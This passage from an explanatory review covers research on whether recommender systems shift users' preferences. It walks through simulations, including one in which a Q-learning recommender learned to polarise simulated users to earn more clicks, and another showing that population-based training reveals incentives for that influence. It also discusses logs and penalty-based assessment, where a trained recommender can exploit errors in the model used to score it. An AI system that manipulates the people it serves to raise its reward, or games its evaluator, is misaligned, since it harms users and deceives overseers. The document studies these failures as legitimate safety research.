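An item cannot push a user's interest to an extreme if the user sees it only a limited number of times. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested a catalogue that keeps growing. When the pool started at 100 items and grew with the square root of time, the drift levelled off under the random recommender and nearly levelled off under a bandit that always shows unseen items first. Under the other bandit, the pool had to gain five new items at every step for the drift to level off. The recommender with exact knowledge of users' interests kept showing them their favourites however fast the pool grew.

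Randomness alone could slow the drift but not stop it, and a small amount sped it up. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the exact recommender, it found items that users responded to more strongly than to their initial favourites, and their interests drifted faster. Larger errors slowed the drift again. Under the rule that Lankireddy and colleagues use, random recommendations lead everyone to the same tastes. A designer who adds randomness to protect users' preferences would need to know which rule better describes how preferences change.

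Kalimeris and colleagues found that updating the system's estimate more slowly reduced amplification in their simulations. That result follows closely from their assumption that users change only as the estimate does. They also tested a more direct remedy on Facebook's video recommender. For three weeks, they multiplied the scores of videos with borderline nudity by 0.1 for about 37,000 users who had been seeing many of them, and compared these users with a control group of about the same size. The treated users saw fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, but the experiment did not measure either group's preferences.

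Only Dean and Morgenstern designed a recommender to keep preferences stable. It shows each user a random mix of items, weighted so that their effects on the user's preferences cancel out. Someone whose tastes lie halfway between two items would see each half of the time. The mathematics works if the system knows the user's initial preferences, if the catalogue has suitable items around those preferences, and if the user becomes less sensitive over time. With constant sensitivity, every new item keeps shifting the user's preferences. The method also gives the recommender an incentive to keep preferences as they are, even where users would welcome a change.

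### If the rule is weaker or runs the other way

In all these models, the programmers assumed that exposure changes preferences and specified how. Krueger and colleagues say that the drift on their platform is there "by construction", and they call the platform an extremely crude representation of reality. So drift in simulated users' preferences is no evidence that real users' preferences drift. The models can still show what would follow if people responded in a certain way, and some of those consequences hold for a wide range of responses.

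Weakening the rule mostly slows the drift. With an interest rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.003, sport on the simulated platform would need about 3,800 showings rather than 380 to reach a 90% chance of a click. For someone who sees ten sports articles a day, that is about a year instead of five or six weeks. Other influences have more time to interfere over a year, but the model leaves them out.

Letting the effect wear off makes a bigger difference. If each showing had half the effect of the one before, all the showings together would add at most 0.006 to an interest before rescaling, and the user's tastes would hardly change. Sensitivity also declines in the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, but only in proportion to 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so an influence that declines this slowly can still eventually erase the user's starting point. An assessor would need to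 know both how large the effect is at first and how quickly it fades to predict long-run drift.

Boredom reverses the rule. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar content, and they point out that this creates a negative feedback loop, unlike the one in their own model. A simple formula by Jiang and colleagues covers both cases:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

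If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially from every starting value except one. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an interest of 5 falls to 4.7, then to 4.43, and approaches 2. The result by Kalimeris and colleagues also depends on the direction of the effect. If users liked high-scoring items less than predicted and low-scoring ones more, their preferences would shrink towards indifference in the same calculation with small learning steps.

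The simulated platform would change in a similar way. Suppose that each showing lowered interest by 0.003, and that a user had an interest of 0.8 in news, 0.6 in music and none in anything else. An accurate recommender would show news about 72 times, until both interests stood at 0.71, and then alternate between the two. The recommender would still change the user's preferences without any incentive to do so, but it would make them more balanced.

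The finding that a recommender still influences preferences without an incentive to change them therefore holds whether exposure makes people like things more or less. It requires only that exposure has some lasting effect, since the recommender still decides what people see. For the same reason, random recommendations are not neutral under either kind of rule. The claims that preferences run to extremes and that accuracy narrows them fail if people get bored with whatever they are shown. A platform might well be stable under such a rule, because its side effects could be harmless or even welcome.

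The simulation by Jiang and colleagues includes both items that people tire of and items that draw them in further, as real catalogues probably do. They drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest for about half of the items. They write that interest runs to an extreme for every item, but their condition for running away permanently holds only where δ is positive. Every recommender except the random one still soon settled on the five items that reinforced interest most. Choosing by current interest was enough, because interest in these items kept growing while interest in the others fell back. Evidence that people usually get bored with repetition would therefore not rule out runaway interests, as long as a few items have the opposite effect and the recommender can find them.

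## Simulation test two: does the recommender gain by changing its users?

In the drift simulations, Farquhar and colleagues removed the recommender's incentive to change its users. Other researchers have kept that incentive to test what a recommender gains by changing people and whether ordinary training leads it to do so. Harm found this way does not count against stability, but designers need to know when the incentive exists before they can remove it. Giving the recommender a short horizon does not reliably remove it.

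### When changing a user pays

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues put numbers on the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. The first showing earns −100, because Bob still objects to such content, but it also converts him, and every further showing earns 100. Doing nothing earns 10 per step as long as Bob is his original self. After his conversion, doing nothing earns −100 and turns him back. Over a horizon of H steps, the totals are:

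always show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

always do nothing: 10H

With two steps, converting Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him earns more when there are three or more steps. If the process never ends and later rewards are discounted, converting him earns more when the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before, is above 0.55. The music recommender described earlier used a discount factor of 0.9.

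These totals add up rewards from two different versions of Bob, each judging the step at which he exists. One could object that the original Bob's −100 is too small a penalty, since he stands to lose his outlook for good, and that it should grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two would keep raising them forever. They also doubt that the two versions' rewards can be compared at all. A recommender that maximises clicks compares them anyway, because it counts a click the same whichever version of the user it comes from.

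As a result, a system can get more total reward by influencing a user even if every version of that user is against it. In another of their examples, the original user gives a reward of 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences them. The changed user gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both versions prefer that the system do nothing, but the changed user gives higher rewards for either action. Over three steps, a system that influences the user twice and then stops gets 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while one that never influences the user gets 15.

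Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, about the average reward per step in the long run:

r̄ = the limit, as h grows, of (total reward over h steps) / h

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and no randomness, in which a particular action can change the user's preferences once and irreversibly. Suppose that some policy, followed after the change, has a higher long-run average than any policy that never causes the change:

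r̄(after the change) − max r̄(without the change) > ε, for some ε above 0

Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes the change, because the loss from causing it is fixed while the advantage grows with every further step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he changes back when left alone, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him brings a fixed loss of 200 and an advantage of 90 per step.

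The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be. If changing a user lost 5 clicks and the changed user then clicked 0.01 times more per step, the recommender would need more than 500 steps to gain clicks overall. The theorem also does not establish that real users can change in ways that permanently raise engagement. The higher average could also come from another effect of the action, such as access to better content, with the change in preferences only a side effect.

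### How the horizon affects influence

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult subject or drawing them into a conspiracy theory takes ten recommendations, a system trained in five-step episodes can't do either within an episode. A longer horizon can also make more of the possible kinds of influence worthwhile, as with Bob.

The horizon also determines which later losses count, so a short one favours clickbait. Suppose that ordinary news earns 2 per step, while clickbait earns 3 but leaves the user so disillusioned that every later recommendation earns only 1. With a horizon of one step, clickbait earns more than news. Over five steps, opening with clickbait earns 7, while showing only news earns 10.

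Even then, the best plan for exactly five steps is to show news four times and then clickbait, for a total of 11, because the objective doesn't account for the distrust that follows. A recommender that makes a new five-step plan before each choice never reaches the last step of any plan, so it keeps showing news. Carroll and colleagues find the same difference in their version of the example. They add that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test was successful.

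Clickbait may also be a counterexample to stability. In the example, clickbait makes users less trusting, which is a change for the worse, even though a one-step recommender gains nothing from their later distrust and so has no incentive to cause it. Carroll and colleagues call this an influence incentive, but only because their definition includes side effects. Because the example assumes the loss of trust, it can't show how much clickbait erodes the trust of real users.

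A single step can also be long enough to create a control incentive. If a post changes someone's opinion and the new opinion leads to a click that the system counts, all within the same step, a myopic objective rewards that influence just as a longer one would.

Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile to form addictive habits, which take longer to build. Each kind of influence may also have more than one threshold. In one example by Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence cannot be completed in one step. It earns less in total than doing nothing over horizons of two to five steps, more over six to 15, and less again from 16 on. An assessor who tried only horizons of three and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

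### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

The best policy in these examples can be worked out with arithmetic, but a recommender in training has to find it by trial and error. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans tested whether one would. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation if the system chooses well afterwards.

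Each episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. Every time, the recommender picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it earns 1 for a click. It has a record of how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many clicks they received. The user's actual preferences, which it never observes, are three click probabilities. There are five users:

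| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Articles from the opposing side polarise users in this simulation. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. The probabilities cannot exceed 75%, and the centrist user never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They call the rule greatly simplified, and they included it mainly to give the recommender an effect it could exploit.

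Under this rule, the recommender can give up clicks now to gain more later by polarising a user. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article first lowers expected clicks by 0.3, because the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. But it raises the chance of a click on the 29 left-wing articles that could follow. Total expected clicks increase if that chance is multiplied by more than about 1.03 on average. With only one article to follow, the factor would have to exceed 1.75.

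After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed which kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist got articles that matched their initial preferences, as expected, since no recommendation could change them.

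The strategy carried over to four users outside the training set. Two were more extreme than the original five, and two had little interest in centrist articles. So the recommender had learned something more general than a fixed sequence for each training user.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of an episode, then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward. Yet whenever they retrained the Q-learning recommender, it converged on the polarising policy with only small variations. Even a small incentive can therefore shape the learned policy, and someone comparing only the rewards would have little reason to suspect that policy.

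The baseline also causes some polarisation, though. About three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing or right-wing user come from the opposing side, and each has the same effect as a deliberate one. Its reward shows that a recommender can do about as well without planning to polarise anyone. It doesn't show how much reward a recommender would get if users' preferences stayed the same.

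### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering that is learnable and user tampering that a recommender exploits. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' preferences. To decide whether a particular recommender exploits tampering, they compare the policy it has learned, π, with π′, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender exploits tampering if π and π′ choose differently in at least one situation.

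Even when tampering can be learned, a recommender may fail to learn it, for example because it has too little data. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore used ordinary Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy. Large platforms would use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. If a deep version had not tampered, it might just have failed to find a better policy that involved tampering.

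They infer exploitation from the order of the recommendations, without training π′. The inference is convincing in this simulation because, if preferences were fixed, a recommender that had just identified a left-wing user would have no reason to spend a quarter of the episode on right-wing articles. Exploitation would be much harder to infer on a real platform. A feed might include opposing views for variety or to find out whether the user likes them, and nobody can retrain the system on people whose preferences aren't changed by recommendations.

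If recommendations change a user's tastes and the system merely follows them, π and π′ might still make the same choice in every situation they encounter. By this definition, there would then be no tampering, however far the tastes had moved. An accurate recommender without an incentive can cause this kind of drift. But a single different choice is enough for exploitation, even if it hardly affects the user.

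### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. Whether it is also revealed depends on the training method. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Myopic training is meant to hide the incentive to change users, because the benefits of changing them exist but arrive too late to affect what the system learns.

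Engineers often put a second learning process around a model's ordinary training. The ordinary training is the inner loop, and the outer loop adjusts how it works. Population-based training, the selection process from the drift experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, is an outer loop. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of the models with copies of the best 20%, and it can also randomly vary settings such as the learning rate. It can therefore reward a model for changes the model made earlier, even if the model itself learns only from its immediate reward.

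Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this question, neither of which contains users. In each, a model can improve its performance either as intended or by changing future conditions. In the prediction test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error.

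The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. In the long run, an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation stands in for changing users because it gives up reward now to make later rewards easier to get. A myopic agent should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

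The standard learners passed both tests without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training, especially in large populations and with short intervals between selections. Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain a few models that happen to give up immediate reward, and selection then copies them.

Some agents failed even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time-scale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it benefits from the better conditions it created. A defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once, but if it keeps defecting it earns −0.5 from then on, which is less than the cooperators' 0.

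They tested the two explanations separately. To test the time-scale explanation, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximises the sum of the rewards over an interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation explanation, they ran Q-learning without an outer loop and with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward counted. If both previous moves were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so its estimates shift towards those values.

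Of 30 such Q-learning agents, ten learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The agents had been given an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and began as if they had just cooperated. Without this unusual start, they always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not indicate how often recommenders designed to be myopic would fail to be so in practice.

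Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with and without population-based training on their simulated news platform, which Farquhar and colleagues later used. The recommender is a supervised model that predicts what a visitor will click on. In 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, and users' interests changed earlier, faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually made up nearly all the traffic.

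Accurate recommenders cause more drift on this platform anyway, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with population-based training changed their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. These results depended on the settings, and held when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

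### Myopic systems that learn long-term strategies

A recommender can also get around a short horizon without an outer loop. Carroll and colleagues describe one that chooses each video separately, without planning a sequence. It predicts how long the user's whole session will last if it recommends a given video, and picks the video with the longest predicted session. They cite YouTube's use of session watch time in 2016 as an example.

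But how long a session lasts depends on what the system recommends later. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on new sessions, it learns how long a session tends to last after each video under the current policy. Choosing the video with the longest predicted session improves the policy, which then produces the data for the next round. In reinforcement learning, this alternation is called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as optimising whole sessions directly.

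The effective horizon of such a recommender is therefore the longest one among the metrics it predicts. Suppose that videos about pandas slightly lower the chance of the next click but lead to much longer sessions. A model that predicts session length would learn to favour them without representing the user's growing interest in pandas. Carroll and colleagues write that real systems may fall short of this result because accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations afterwards. They add that no one has yet studied how much these factors limit a recommender's influence in practice.

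### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy for incentives revealed by outer loops, and Farquhar and colleagues also tested it later. The learners rotate among copies of an environment, changing places after every step, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop compares them, and selection no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice.

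In the small tests, this reduced undesired behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning agents learned to defect. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the news platform, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of the drift when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly made learning harder. All the copies start with the same users, but the users then change differently in each copy, so a choice that works in one may be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues conclude that context swapping is unsuitable for this environment.

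The method would also be harder to use on a live platform, because it assumes that the copies don't affect one another, and there is only one copy of each person. Engineers could rotate recommenders among separate groups of users, but the groups would differ from the start, and people in one group may talk to people in another. Swapping also only redistributes the benefits. If all the recommenders make the same kind of sacrifice, each receives users whom the others have changed.

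### Users who resist or leave

All these results depend on how the simulated users respond. If opposing articles made people more moderate, the Q-learning recommender would gain nothing from its polarising phase. It might find another way to raise later clicks, or there might be none. The study supports the more general claim that a recommender with a long horizon can learn to influence its users in whatever ways increase total clicks, at least when the problem is small enough to solve almost perfectly.

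Kasirzadeh and Evans call for repeating the simulation with deep Q-learning, more sources, longer episodes, and users with more complex preferences that also change for reasons outside the platform. Their simulation also doesn't let users leave. Every user stays for all 30 articles, however unwelcome they are, so the recommender loses only a few clicks by polarising someone.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates users who can leave the platform. A "polarization agent" learned to build users' trust with content they liked and then shift their beliefs with extreme content, until most belief scores were close to −0.8 or 0.8. Close to half of the users in the political centre left, and the click rate for centrists peaked at a lower level than for other users. If polarisation was the agent's set goal, as its name and the title suggest,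 the experiment shows that these simulated users can be polarised, but not that polarising them would increase engagement. A recommender rewarded for clicks may well not have gained by polarising centrists, because it would lose all future clicks from those who left.

Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people in a social network who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much. In earlier models of this kind, users passively consumed everything and were influenced by all of it. Resistance slows influence and raises its fixed cost, in the terms of Theorem 1. If a change would still increase engagement permanently, the recommender still gains from it, but only over a longer horizon. If users return to their old preferences as soon as they notice the change, the lasting advantage disappears.

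More realistic simulators exist, but researchers mostly use them to improve performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) runs its experiments on KuaiSim, a simulator built from data on a short-video platform. Its simulated users can click, watch for a long time, like, comment, follow, forward, dislike or end the session. The study measures long-term recommendation performance and whether a method for narrowing the choice of items keeps the good ones. It also reports that clicks in the simulator varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on users' preferences. A recommender rewarded for clicks would therefore gain little in KuaiSim by turning one kind of user into another, since both click about equally often. If it left users' preferences alone, that wouldn't show whether it would do the same with people whose clicks depend on what they like.

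These training methods are already used in products. *RecoMind* describes a way to convert existing supervised recommenders to reinforcement learning using a simulated training environment. Its developers deployed the resulting policy on a video streaming platform, where engagement rose significantly, in line with their offline results. Because the objective covers a whole session, the policy could in principle gain by changing the user's preferences. The rise in engagement is not enough to tell whether the policy found better videos for users' existing tastes or changed those tastes.

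## Reading preference change from recorded behaviour

Platforms log the items they show real users and how those users react. These logs can cover millions of people over years, but a change in people's tastes can leave the same record as a change in the feed.

Suppose a user clicks on 2 of 10 political clips in March and 12 of 40 in April, so the click rate rises from 20% to 30%. The user's taste may have changed, so that any political clip now has a 30% chance of a click. Or the system may have become better at choosing clips. Perhaps this user has always clicked on 40% of clips about local politics and none about national politics. If the feed contained five of each in March, and 30 local and 10 national clips in April, the expected number of clicks would be 2 in March and 12 in April.

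The user's taste may also have stayed the same while the system's estimate of it improved. Suppose the chance of a click on a political clip was 30% all along, but the system underestimated it and showed few such clips. This user would have a 38% chance of clicking on two or fewer out of ten, so the low rate in March could easily be chance. As the estimate improved, the system showed more political clips. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a similar case, in which it attributes a lasting change in a short-video feed to demand for celebrity content that the recommender had under-served.

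### Telling the explanations apart

The platform could separate these explanations by adding some randomly chosen political clips to the feed in both months, half of them local and half national. The system's predictions would not affect this sample, so each explanation implies a different pair of click rates:

| Explanation | Random clips in March | Random clips in April |
|---|---|---|
| The taste changed | 20% | 30% |
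| The system chose better clips | 20% | 20% |
| The system discovered an old taste | 30% | 30% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the platform would need to show a user about 300 random clips in each month, which few users would put up with. It could spread the clips over many users, but it would then learn only about their average taste. A rise in that average would not show that the recommender had caused it, since an election campaign could have the same effect.

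Some platforms already collect data that help determine whether recommendations change preferences. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses "holdback" data, which record how often people stream something when the platform withholds the recommendation. If people in the holdback group watch as much political content as everyone else, the recommendations probably did not create the demand.

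Platforms can also vary recommendations at random. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one kind of title, such as unscripted shows, in place of others. Because the assignment was random, existing tastes cannot explain why one group watches more unscripted shows than another, but easier access can. To find out whether tastes had changed, researchers would have to offer all the groups the same titles afterwards. Going back to the ordinary feed would not be enough, because its recommendations would still differ between groups based on what they had watched during the experiment.

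### What ordinary logs leave out

Most analysts lack such experiments, and often lack a full record of what people saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The app stored the lists its recommender generated, but not which articles appeared on the screen. Of the 11,440 clicks that could be compared with a list from the same day, only 11.29% were on articles in that list. Lists of the same length, drawn at random from all the articles recommended that day, would have matched 9.13% of these clicks.

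Most people in this app reached articles by routes other than recommendations, and headline sections alone accounted for 65.4% of clicks. If someone began to read more about politics, the recommendation logs would therefore do little to explain why. Even when a clicked article was on that day's recommendation list, this is weak evidence that the recommendation led to the click, because the logs do not record which came first.

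The app also asks users which categories they prefer and lets them revise their answers, but it stores only the current answers, so these can't show whether anyone's interests have changed. They are still informative about what people read. The category that a user clicked on most was among their stated interests for 77% of users, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the answers between users.

Comparing logs of different sizes can also exaggerate differences in variety. A short list of clicks usually looks less varied than a long list of recommendations, even if both come from the same mix. On one measure of variety across categories, the average gap between recommendations and clicks was 0.288. When Park compared equal numbers of each, among users with at least five clicks, the gap shrank to 0.032. By another measure, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, so the difference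 in variety was not purely an effect of sample size.

Logs can mislead even when the platform has recorded everything relevant. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that common engineering practices lead systems to ignore features they have observed. One such practice is to build a recommender from separate modules that use different data. Suppose one module shows more political clips in the evening, when people click more on everything, and an analyst's data leave out the time of day. The analyst would find that users click more when the feed is more political, and might wrongly conclude that political content makes people more engaged.

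### Habit or lasting taste

*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) states that if two models predict the same distribution of interactions, no amount of such data can show which is correct. An analyst has to rule one out by assumption or find data on which their predictions differ.

Economists face a similar problem when they study repeat purchases. In *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026), Dano, Honoré and Weidner analysed 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households. In 59% of cases, a household bought the same category as the time before. People may repeat a purchase because they have always liked the product or because the last purchase made them more likely to choose it again, and only the second is a change caused by consumption.

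Stable differences in taste can look like habit in purchase records. Suppose that half of all households choose cola 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and past purchases have no effect. Households that have just bought cola are mostly from the first half, so 68% of them choose it again. Now suppose instead that all households are alike and repeat their last choice 68% of the time out of habit. Pairs of consecutive purchases would look the same in both cases.

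Longer histories can separate these two cases. If households differ only in taste, one that has bought two colas in a row is even more likely to be a cola lover, and the chance of a third cola rises to 76%. If only habit matters, the chance stays at 68%. The method of Dano and colleagues relies on such histories and needs at least three purchases after the first one observed. It allows each household to have its own tastes without requiring the analyst to estimate them.

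But the method assumes that these underlying tastes stay fixed and that people's past choices do not affect the conditions under which they choose later. The second assumption is reasonable for supermarket prices, which do not depend on what one household bought last week. A recommender violates it by design because it uses each click to decide what to show next, so the method cannot be applied directly to a recommender's logs.

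### Estimating hidden preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to use logs to estimate, before anyone deploys a new recommender, how it would change its users' preferences. They treat a user's preferences as a hidden vector *u*, and the value of an item *x* to that user as the dot product u·x. At each step, the user sees a selection of items, called a slate, and picks one item. The logs contain the slates and the choices.

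To get from choices to preferences, the method needs a choice model, a rule for how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one:

chance of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x)

The number β determines how closely choices follow preferences. Suppose half of a slate is politics, which a user values at 0.5, and half is sport, which the user values at 0. The user picks politics 62% of the time if β = 1 and 88% if β = 4. An analyst who sees a user pick politics 62% of the time could therefore infer a value of 0.5 if β is 1, or 0.125 if β is 4.

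Carroll and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst knows the choice model. They considered learning it together with the rule for how preferences change, but the standard algorithm for this requires assumptions that they thought real users would violate. Their assumption is still weaker than those of earlier simulations, in which the programmer specified both the choice model and how preferences change.

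A transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, learns from logged behaviour how preferences change. It takes a user's past slates and choices as input and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses this distribution to predict what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network to make the logged choices as likely as possible, so it doesn't require data on users' actual preferences.

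The trained network can then simulate a user's future under a new recommender. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a slate, and the simulation draws a choice according to the predicted probabilities. The simulation then adds the slate and the choice to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging over many simulated futures gives an estimate of how the user's preferences would change.

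An earlier recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. A simulation can start from these preferences and estimate what would have happened under a different recommender from the beginning. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forward ones.

### Measuring departures from "safe shifts"

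Carroll and colleagues judge the estimated changes by comparing them with "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they consider reasonably trustworthy. They flag large departures from these shifts, without defining harm directly. The safe shifts are two of the baselines discussed earlier, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under a random recommender.

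The metric takes the items that a user picks under the new recommender and values them twice, once by the preferences the user has developed and once by the "safe" ones:

departure = sum over all steps of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ^safe)

If a recommender turns someone who dislikes political content into an enthusiast, the political clips they now choose have a high value by their new preferences but a low value by their old ones. This is a large departure from their old preferences, even though engagement looks excellent.

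Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, with users' preferences starting at around 130 degrees. Users' choices were most predictable when their preferences were at around 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences moved there. They trained the network on 7,500 logged trajectories of 10 steps each and checked its predictions on another 2,500. On those, it predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences changed.

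They then trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. With direct access to the true users for training and scoring, the average totals were:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
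| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced the most engagement, but the items users chose scored slightly below zero by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised that score to 6.21 and reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

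The most relevant case for stability is the myopic recommender without a penalty, which had no incentive to change these users because each choice depended on the preferences they already had when the slate arrived. The departure from their initial preferences was still 3.72 (5.71 − 1.99), about half of the 7.57 for long-horizon training. In this simulation, removing the incentive would therefore have left a considerable side effect. Whether that effect was harmful depends on whether initial preferences are accepted as the standard, and these users would also have changed under a random recommender.

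### When the estimate is too favourable

On a real platform, an assessor would have to score recommenders with the learned model, because the true preferences are hidden. Carroll and colleagues tested what difference this makes by scoring the same long-horizon recommenders both ways:

| Score | No penalty: true | No penalty: estimated | With penalty: true | With penalty: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
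| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The learned model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one. It estimated that recommender's departure from initial preferences at 4.30, when the true value was 7.57. An assessor who required a score of at least 1 by initial preferences would have approved a recommender whose true score was −0.08.

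The ranking was also less reliable when the recommenders were similar. Carroll and colleagues trained another penalised recommender entirely on the learned model's simulated users. The model estimated a total of 15.15 for this recommender and 14.87 for the one trained on the true users. The true totals were 15.52 and 16.05, so the model ranked the two in the wrong order. A recommender trained on a model can exploit that model's errors, so an assessor should be wary of using one model for both training and testing.

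The errors might be larger with real logs. The policies that generated the simulated logs chose slates at random, regardless of the user's earlier choices. The simulated logs therefore contain many comparisons that an ordinary log lacks, which should make it easier to separate the effect of a slate from the taste that led a recommender to select it. Carroll and colleagues hope that the variety of policies on real platforms will help a model generalise, but they warn that it may fail if a new policy leads users into situations unlike those in the training data. A strongly manipulative recommender is likely to lead users into such situations.

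### The wrong choice model

Carroll and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed choice model is wrong. When they gave the network incorrect values of β, its estimates of preferences remained close to the best possible ones. Larger errors worsened both these estimates and the predictions of users' choices. Since choices are observable, an analyst could try several choice models and prefer the one that best predicts what people pick.

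This test varied how consistently users choose but not the form of the choice rule. Real people may choose out of habit, click on whatever is at the top or pick nothing, which the simulated users could not do. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices. In their experiment, restricting the network to distributions with a few smooth peaks was enough to recover good estimates for the simulated users, but that restriction might not suit real ones.

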